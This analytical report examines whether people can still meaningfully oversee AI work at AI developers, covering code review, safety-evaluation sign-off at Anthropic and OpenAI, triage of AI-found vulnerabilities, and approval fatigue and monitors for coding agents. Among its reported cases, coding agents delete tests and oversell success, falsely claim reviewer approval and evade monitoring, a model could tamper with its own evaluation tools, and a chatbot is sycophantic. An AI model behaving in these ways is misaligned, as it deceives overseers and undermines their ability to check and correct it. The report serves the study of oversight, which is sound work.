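The speed at which AI reviewers are improving is a stronger reason to expect them to replace people. The best model's miss rate in CRBugBench fell from 52% to 28% between February and July 2026, and developers have released newer models since. If miss rates keep falling this quickly, arguments based on today's rates will soon be out of date. But the benchmark measures only bugs that people eventually noticed, so it can't show whether AI reviewers are improving as quickly at other parts of the job.

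One part of review is judging whether a change does what people wanted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that, without a separate statement of what the code should do, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the missing behavior as something the task didn't require.

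Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, found a much larger gap in reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. Three AI reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns that earlier reviewers had raised. Most of the concerns they missed were about rules that were unnecessary, out of date or untrue. The AI reviewers had no web access, which some of these judgements may have needed, and review tools built for code may not look for such problems. But they had access to the whole repository, so missing project files can't explain the result.

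Supporters of AI review can reply that companies should write better specifications. That would help with requirements people can state in advance, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification is right. A person could do that before the agent starts work and leave the code to machines, but this works only if the person anticipates the cases that matter.

AI reviewers might also miss faults because the model that wrote the code has learned to hide them. OpenAI considers this a risk because it uses the same model to write and review code. It checks for signs of this by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in Codex's code and in people's code, and concluded in 2025 that the reviewer remained similarly effective on both. That comparison can't rule out hidden faults, since it includes only problems the reviewer noticed. A different model or a person would be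 a more independent check, if they were skilled enough to spot the problem.

Accountability is the other common reason for keeping people. The CRBugBench paper proposes leaving only narrow, low-consequence changes entirely to machines and having an accountable person make the final decision on the rest. A company can hold a named owner responsible for a change that nobody has read, but that owner can't explain why it seemed safe. Requiring the owner's approval doesn't solve this if the owner relies on the AI reviewer's verdict, which Trębacz says people at OpenAI have already begun to do.

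How much a human reviewer adds depends on how closely they read. Of every 1,000 bugs in CRBugBench, Opus 5 missed about 281, and people caught about 102 of those. If people skimmed and missed 80% of all bugs instead of 50%, and the correlation between their misses and Opus 5's stayed the same, they would catch only about 25 of the 281.

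## Does sign-off on safety evaluations still rest on human judgement?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, named people still decide whether to deploy a model. Neither company's published process lets a classifier exempt a model from human approval, as a classifier can for changes in the Claude Code team's lowest tier. But AI now does some of the testing and checking behind the documents those people read. Models also now do so well on several of the tests that the results no longer help anyone judge how close a model is to a dangerous ability.

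### Who does each step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model in February, describes the sign-off process. Three teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and summarized their findings. A fourth team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critical review of the summary. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, received both documents and decided which safeguards the model needed.

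| Step | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Staff ran most of them, and outside groups ran some | Claude debugged the testing software |
| Grading the results | Specialists graded biology reports and read some transcripts | Automated audits assessed thousands of transcripts, and Claude compared results across tests |
| Judging the threshold | Sixteen staff answered a survey, and executives weighed it | No direct part |
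| Writing the report | Three teams wrote it and a fourth criticized it | Claude reviewed drafts for some later models |
| Approving the release | Two executives decided | No direct part |

People did most of the work in the biological weapons evaluations. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists wrote research plans with or without the model's help, and experts graded the plans. More than a dozen specialists also probed the model for dangerous knowledge.

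Trials with people are slow, though, and their conditions vary. In a virology trial, participants using Opus 4.6 scored lower than an earlier group using Opus 4.5, but they had three days for the task instead of four, which Anthropic noted might explain part of the difference. The shorter time didn't affect the decision, because the participants' plans still averaged 6.6 critical errors, and only an average below 1.8 would have raised concern.

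Claude played a larger part in the tests of whether the model could do AI research. The tasks in those tests consist of code, which a computer can run and score.

### When a model repairs its own tests

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 "extensively" to debug the software used to evaluate the model, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this access to influence the tools that measure it. The company considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims and had found no sign of such aims.

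That second reason is partly circular, since the search for dangerous aims also relied on automated tools. Outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute ran their own tests, though, so it isn't entirely circular.

An ordinary mistake is a more likely problem than sabotage. Suppose Claude repairs a grading script, and the new version rejects correct answers that are in an unexpected format. The model being tested then scores too low and looks less dangerous than it is. Anthropic ran each of its AI research tests 30 times and usually reported the best score, which protects against a failure in a few runs but not against a script that rejects the right answer every time.

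AI can also catch such mistakes. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried having Claude compare results across all its AI research tests. Claude found grading failures and two tasks whose rules the model had broken. It matched careful human readers on the rule-breaking, which they had already found in the previous model's transcripts. Anthropic planned to use Claude more for this.

Some errors surfaced only after the release. In February and March, Anthropic lowered three published scores, by at most 0.24 percentage points, after an improved detector found cheating that the original had missed. The tests measured general ability, so the corrections had no bearing on safety.

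Anthropic also warned that, as deadlines stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". If those changes are to evaluation code, a fault in them could mislead the people deciding whether to release a model. A rule that rates changes by the harm they could do to customers might still put evaluation code in a low tier, because that code never reaches customers.

### Sixteen people and one missing answer

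Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely. Opus 4.6 had exceeded the cutoffs on most of the automated tests meant to show that a model was well short of that threshold. In one test, it sped up code 427-fold with experimental tooling, against a cutoff of 300-fold. Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests in this area no longer provided useful evidence.

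The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey in which 16 technical staff judged whether three months of work on the surrounding tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The system card gives the result as none out of 16.

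Anthropic's February risk report relied on this survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five respondents never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person as a no because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the description.

The survey had larger problems. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was impossible. Staff could read in the survey's title and introduction that it would help rule the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could also bias the results.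 METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The sample was also small. Even if all 16 respondents had clearly said no, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't make respondents better at predicting what a model could do with tools that didn't exist yet.

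METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Its own testing persuaded it, along with the absence of any public report, after months of use, that the model had automated a key field of research. Much of the evidence that the decision was right therefore came after the release.

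The survey shows that sign-off can come to depend more on human judgement without that judgement becoming more reliable. Anthropic seems to have recognized how weak its case was, since it called its conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote the additional report on sabotage risk that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### What changed in later models

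All Things How reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card. According to the review, Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed.

Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the August risk report, which covers Mythos 5. The review took 24 minutes, and the model noted its conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the 186-page report at length, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Claude raised a concern he shares, that developers know what they are going to measure and may end up optimizing for those measurements. A review like this can improve a draft, but there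 is no sign that the model could have stopped the report's publication.

Anthropic also found a replacement for its outgrown tests in CoBench, described in the August report. CoBench gives a model technical problems that Anthropic's staff solved in the past and counts how often it diagnoses the root cause. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its researchers would score about 85%. This gives decision-makers a score that can still rise, which the survey of 16 did not. But people chose the 85% mark, and diagnosing a known problem is easier to grade than deciding which problem to work on.

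Some later releases needed less new evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, concluded that the model didn't advance beyond the company's most capable one. If a stronger model has already passed, requiring less new evidence for a weaker one is reasonable. The weaker model's approval then depends on the earlier judgement, so any mistake in that judgement carries over.

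The August report also describes a review before Anthropic's own staff can use a new model. Mowshowitz reports that it is much shorter than the review before a public launch and consists mostly of discussions among senior people. Most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, because the final one is too new. Of the sign-offs Anthropic describes, this one relies most on human judgement, even though reviewers have the least evidence to consider. Anthropic began with a limited internal release of Model 2 in places where it had better controls.

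### Nine releases in seven months

Anthropic averages one public release every 26 days, so the people signing off have time to read the material. The Opus 4.6 system card has more than 210 pages and would take about seven hours to read at two minutes a page. An executive can find that time between releases, but Anthropic would have needed hundreds of people to read its September merges.

The shorter interval puts more pressure on the people producing and checking the evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Opus 4.6 for biological risks. METR officially began reviewing the February risk report on March 6 and published its review on May 8, 63 days later. At Anthropic's average pace, a company would release two more models during a review of that length. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which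 the review didn't cover.

Counting releases overstates the review work for a model like Opus 4.8, whose reviewers could rely on an earlier assessment. It also omits Model 2, which Anthropic had to assess although it has no plans to release it, and the reviews done before internal use, when reviewers have the least time and evidence.

Sign-off has no close equivalent of a revert rate to show how often the people deciding were wrong. The closest evidence is a company changing an earlier conclusion. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. According to Mowshowitz, it also changed a February rating in hindsight from "very low" to "low". These changes show that people at Anthropic revisit their judgements, but two are too few to show whether faster releases are making those judgements worse.

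### Why 1.97 was not the same as "less than two"

By August, Anthropic had replaced the threshold based on an entry-level researcher with one based on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the new threshold's two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI doing that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

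The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers from the confidential version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

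At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes only about 11 days' less progress in a year, measured at the old rate, than it would at exactly twice the pace. The difference matters because Anthropic had said it planned to complete several safeguards by the time it reached two, including ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for problems. Reading "less than two" instead of "roughly two" could lead someone to assume there was still time, rather than ask whether the safeguards were ready.

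METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic set that threshold well short of the danger that worries it most, in which AI research accelerates itself and one year of progress equals a thousandfold or much larger increase in scale.

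In a separate assessment of the company's pace in October, most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

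The estimate also depends on which models are included. It was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's recent unreleased models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Adding them changed the result by 0.2, several times the gap between 1.97 and two. The starting point matters too, because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

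The second condition is also open to interpretation. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold if the doubling only had to be "plausibly" and "mostly" due to AI, but not if AI had to account for all of it.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

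METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the public version. The executives who sign off face the same difficulty, since they have to give a yes-or-no answer about a quantity that people with extensive access can't estimate to within a factor of two.

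Staff surveys haven't settled how much AI speeds up work. In the February survey, respondents estimated on average that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 152%, to about two and a half times its previous level. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Speeding up one task may also not shorten a project by as much, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run.

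### OpenAI's reviews before launch

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework requires safeguards before release if a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

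That second rule became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also cited a recent incident involving Hugging Face. A review just before launch would come too late for a model that could do damage during training.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and doubted that anyone could yet make them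 as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, the company trains models without internet access. If monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reports.

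Automation plays a different role here than in evaluating Opus 4.6. The monitoring software can stop a model's training, but the absence of an alarm doesn't count as approval. A false alarm wastes some training time, and a person can restart the job. If the software misses a problem, people still have to review the model before it moves on.

A safety case could also make human review easier. A reviewer who gets only a hundred test results has to work out what they show together. In a safety case, the developer has to explain how the results support its conclusion, so the reviewer can look for the weakest step in the argument. For Opus 4.6, that step would have been the claim that 16 staff could rule out a capability, which is roughly what METR criticized.

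Under this method, however, a model that used to need one decision before launch needs several, and a long training run may need more along the way. Teams that are short of time will be tempted to have a model draft the arguments. Language models write very well, and it is hard to tell a well-written safety case from a sound one without checking the evidence.

### Deadlines, rivals and a flattering chatbot

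Concern about rushed sign-off predates the current volume of AI-generated work. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, when they had previously had several months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

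The reply is plausible for automated tests, since a computer can run a thousand test questions overnight. But automation doesn't shorten the time an expert needs to think of a new kind of attack, and the people complaining were mostly worried about testing that depends on such experts.

OpenAI updated its framework the same month. The Decoder noted a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't increase. The clause makes competition an explicit consideration in sign-off, unrelated to the amount of evidence reviewers have to read.

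These problems have different causes and need different fixes. More readers would help with the thousands of transcripts that Anthropic's automated audits now assess, so that problem comes from volume. A test that models have outgrown needs to be replaced with a harder one, however many readers there are. With more time, people could have repaired the Opus 4.6 testing software themselves, or at least checked Claude's repairs. A single company can't easily relieve competitive pressure, because it may fall behind if it takes longer than its rivals.

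The causes also reinforce each other. If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, then AI partly explains the short time between models. Short deadlines led Anthropic to use Claude on its own evaluations. But Anthropic chooses when to release a model, and faster research doesn't oblige it to launch one every 26 days.

Sign-off can fail without any of this. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and reinforced users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

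OpenAI's automated tests of the new version had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. But some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behavior seemed slightly off. None of the launch tests measured flattery, so the people deciding had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favorable results. They launched the model, and OpenAI later called that the wrong decision.

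People at OpenAI had examined the model closely enough to notice that something was wrong, but their doubts couldn't stop the launch. They weren't overwhelmed with AI-written reports. Anthropic had the opposite problem with Opus 4.6, because its test results were no longer informative and it had to rely on people's impressions. Better tests would have helped in both cases. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, and that concerns about a model's behavior could in future block a launch even when the test results looked good.

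## How are red-team findings and alerts sorted when machines produce them by the thousand?

Anthropic's executives sign off on a new model about once a month, but the people doing triage can receive thousands of findings in that time. Nobody can read them all closely, so companies narrow them down in steps. Models can do the early filtering and rating, which leaves people to confirm and fix the most serious findings.

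Fewer findings come out of each step than go in. Triage is meant to remove findings that are wrong or trivial, but some of the missing ones are real problems nobody has reached yet.

Anthropic has published detailed figures for one such process, its search for security holes in open-source software. They show how well a model's findings hold up when people check them, and where real findings stall.

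### From suspicion to report

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which Claude first scores every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. Anthropic then assigns each copy of Mythos Preview a different file from among the highest-scoring ones, so that the copies don't all report the same bug. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to test whether a suspected bug is real, and writes a report with steps for reproducing it. Another copy judges whether the bug is "real and interesting", which filters out real bugs that would affect hardly anyone.

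People at Anthropic or an outside security firm then reproduce the bug, rate its severity again, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the project's maintainers.

Many of the early findings were easy to confirm because they were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects these errors as the program runs. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all 112 were real. Few red-team findings about a model's behavior can be tested so clearly.

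### From 23,019 candidates to 97 fixes

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the results for bugs that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the software security company Echo's counts for all severities on the same date.

| Stage | Rated high or critical | All severities |
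|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Mythos Preview | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Fixed | 75 | 97 |

About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, but people had checked only 8% of the candidates. Echo cautions that the checked findings were probably not a random sample, so they may have been better than the rest. Anthropic's projection assumes that the rest are just as good. Its reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the checked findings as both real and at least high in severity, and by applying that rate to all 6,202 it expects nearly 3,900 such bugs. If only 40% of the unchecked ones were confirmed, the total would be about 2,900.

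Many of the reports skipped human checking. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors manually validated every report before it went out, and that Anthropic would announce any relaxation of its rules in advance. By late May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 reports without further assessment, at the maintainers' request. If Help Net Security's total counts the same reports, these made up 71% of all the reports maintainers received. Sending unchecked reports may be sensible, since maintainers can often judge a report on familiar code faster than an outside firm can, but they then have to check the reports as well as fix the bugs.

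### Where the findings pile up

In May, no one had yet checked about 4,450 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. People had confirmed another 827 findings with an estimated rating of high or critical, but Anthropic hadn't yet reported them. Maintainers had received 455 more that they hadn't visibly fixed.

Although the longest queue was for checking findings, hiring more people to check them would mostly have lengthened the next queue. Anthropic already had hundreds of confirmed bugs to report, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. A high or critical bug took two weeks to patch on average. The maintainers' time limited how many bugs got fixed, but faster checking could still have helped them decide which to fix first.

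The low number of fixes also has more innocent explanations. Anthropic usually gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a vulnerability, and many still had time left. Some also fix bugs without announcing it. But the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it wouldn't release.

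Anthropic can't publish details of unpatched security holes without helping attackers. For some of these holes, it has published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that it can release later. If the document matches the hash, readers will know that Anthropic had it when it published the hash. This can confirm individual bugs, but not the totals.

Companies fix bugs faster in code they control. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. An AI developer fixing its internal software also doesn't have to wait for volunteers. If the problem is in a model's behavior, though, the fix may require more training, and engineers can't be sure the training will remove the behavior without causing another problem.

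### Can a model rate severity?

If people can check only a fraction of the findings, the severity rating largely decides which ones they see. In April, Mythos Preview seemed good at rating severity. Expert contractors agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%.

Agreement was lower in the May results. Of the 1,587 findings that reviewers confirmed as real, they kept only 69% at high or critical severity. The drop is probably larger than the figures suggest, because a finding downgraded from critical to high still counted toward the 69%. The earlier bugs may have been more clear-cut because Anthropic sends the most serious ones to reviewers first, or the reviewers may have applied different standards.

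Help Net Security describes a harsher test. By May, 27 of the bugs had received CVE numbers, which identify publicly known vulnerabilities. Independent scorers and the affected maintainers rated them again:

| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Mythos Preview had rated 13 of the 27 too high and one too low. The sample is small, but the individual cases suggest why the ratings were wrong. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' workflows, but the maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Severity depends partly on who can reach the flawed code and what they could do with it, which the code alone often doesn't show. A developer sorting its own alerts has the same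 problem unless its model has information about how the company's systems connect.

Reviewers had little chance of catching a severity rating that was too low, though someone eventually notices one that is too high. They seem to have checked only about 150 of the roughly 16,800 findings that Mythos Preview rated medium or low (less than 1%). Some of these findings may matter in combination. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that the model could chain several low-severity bugs into a serious attack, and that this helped them with triage.

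With little effort, reviewers could check a random sample of the low-rated findings for serious bugs. If they checked 300 and found none, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the 16,800 low-rated findings were serious. That could still leave up to about 168 serious bugs.

### When the reports are bad

Open-source maintainers also receive many AI-written reports that are wrong. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, responded. In January 2026 they stopped paying rewards for security reports, to discourage low-quality ones. They also tried receiving reports through GitHub, but announced in February that they would return to HackerOne, their previous platform, because they needed to discuss reports privately, record their quality, ban people who abused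 the system and publish false reports clearly marked as invalid.

These measures make bad reports less rewarding to send and quicker to dismiss. SRLabs, a security consultancy, recommends that companies apply similar measures to findings from their own AI tools. It says each finding should come with a way to reproduce the problem, a failing test, or an explanation of how an attacker could reach the vulnerable code before anyone works on it. It also recommends merging duplicates and limiting how many findings a tool can raise on each pull request. SRLabs warns that without limits, teams either get overwhelmed by findings or learn to ignore the tool.

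None of this solves Anthropic's problem with Mythos Preview, whose reports mostly describe real bugs and include steps to reproduce them. Good evidence makes a bug faster to confirm, but someone still has to write and release the fix.

Maintainers under pressure may also try to reduce the number of reports rather than the risk. SRLabs gives the example of OpenSC, a library for smart cards, where a contributor proposed replacing a function partly because it attracted automated warnings. Eli Schwartz, who pointed this out on a security mailing list, thought the aim was to stop the reports, not necessarily to make the software safer.

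The same discussion raised doubts about Anthropic's earlier report that it had validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities found by Opus 4.6. Joe Malcolm looked up the three that Anthropic gave as examples and found no CVE numbers for any of them and no released fix for two. The findings could still be correct, but users aren't protected until they install a fix.

### Sorting the results of automated audits

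Developers also use AI to audit how a new model behaves, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Typically, one model plays a user who tries to provoke bad behavior, another scores the resulting conversations, and people concentrate on those with the worst scores. Reviewers have to read what the model did and decide whether it was deceptive, careless or reasonable, because they can't confirm these findings by watching a program crash.

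Some of this behavior also occurs in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organization Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Other agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

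At that rate, even a good AI judge could flag more innocent transcripts than bad ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain severe misbehavior, and the judge catches 90% of those but flags 5% of the others. It would flag 18 bad transcripts and 49 innocent ones, so about 27% of its flags would be right. If it flagged only 1% of the innocent ones, about 65% would be right.

This still helps a great deal. Reviewers have 67 transcripts to read instead of 1,000, and bad ones are common enough among the 67 that reviewers are less likely to miss them. But nobody reads the two bad transcripts that the judge missed. To find out how many it misses, people have to read transcripts it didn't flag, and in this example they would read more than 450, on average, to find one bad one. A company short of reviewers will be tempted to skip that work because nearly all of it turns up nothing.

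### Ninety-seven percent approval

Some alerts go straight to the person using an agent. In its standard manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

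By August the figure was 97%, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people have stopped reading. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve, so they do say no when they have something substantial to consider.

Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by planting dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text of the request had changed. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code screens actions automatically instead of asking the user about each one.

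| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests, while the classifier's performance didn't decline.

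Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. In CRBugBench, by contrast, human reviewers added about ten percentage points to what the best AI reviewer caught. The testers added little because they caught too few commands overall, not because they missed the same ones as the classifier. The correlation between their misses, using the earlier formula, is only about 0.09.

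People guarding their own company's database might well be more careful than paid testers with nothing at stake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It used the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* to support making auto mode the default for many customers that month.

Data from real use show a similar pattern, but less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some manual users may also have seen few approval requests. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and nearly half of the users with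 such rules had allowed practically anything.

Auto mode still makes mistakes. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), published by Unless, a company that sells AI agents, reports that Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% by testing it against attacks, and still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. The company would rather have someone decide in advance what an agent can reach, and have software enforce those limits, than have people or classifiers judge every action as it happens.

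### When another agent gives permission

OpenAI combines fixed limits with an AI reviewer. *Auto-review* explains that Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can use. Codex can act within those limits without review. For actions outside them, such as editing a protected file or contacting a blocked website, a second agent can decide instead of the user.

The second agent sees the proposed action and a shortened record of the conversation, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and the first agent has to find a safer method or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the first agent's current turn so that it can't keep trying variations until one gets through.

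A user can overrule a refusal, but this allows only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse again. OpenAI also tells customers who get too many approval requests to adjust the sandbox so that safe, routine work doesn't need approval. That is better than asking a reviewer, human or AI, to approve the same harmless command hundreds of times. But it depends on setting the limits well, because the reviewer never sees a harmful action that the sandbox permits.

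AI developers also use automatic approval for their own work. Anthropic employees told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, across all use of Claude Code, auto mode lets Claude work nine times longer between interruptions. With fewer interruptions, people approve fewer actions without thinking, but they also have fewer chances to notice that an agent has misunderstood the task.

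### Alerts from agents inside the company

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools that show what their agents are doing, and monitor those instead.

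The whole company has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers publish figures on how well they oversee their agents. For its own agents, it reports about 30,000 running at once, more than a billion decisions in August, and roughly one action in 47,000 blocked.

If "decisions" and "actions" mean the same thing, Anthropic blocked about 21,000 actions that month. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 115 hours a day, or 14 people working every day. The two terms could well mean the same thing, since a billion decisions spread across 30,000 agents running around the clock would be one per agent every 80 seconds, a believable pace for single steps such as running a command. But if the block rate covers only some kinds of actions, there would be fewer blocks.

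Most blocks may not need human review. When a classifier stops a command, the agent can often look for a safer way to finish the task, and a false alarm causes only a short delay. People could read the most serious cases and a random sample of the others. Reading a 1% sample of 21,000 blocks would take about 35 hours a month.

Some alerts need a quick human response. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the model. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

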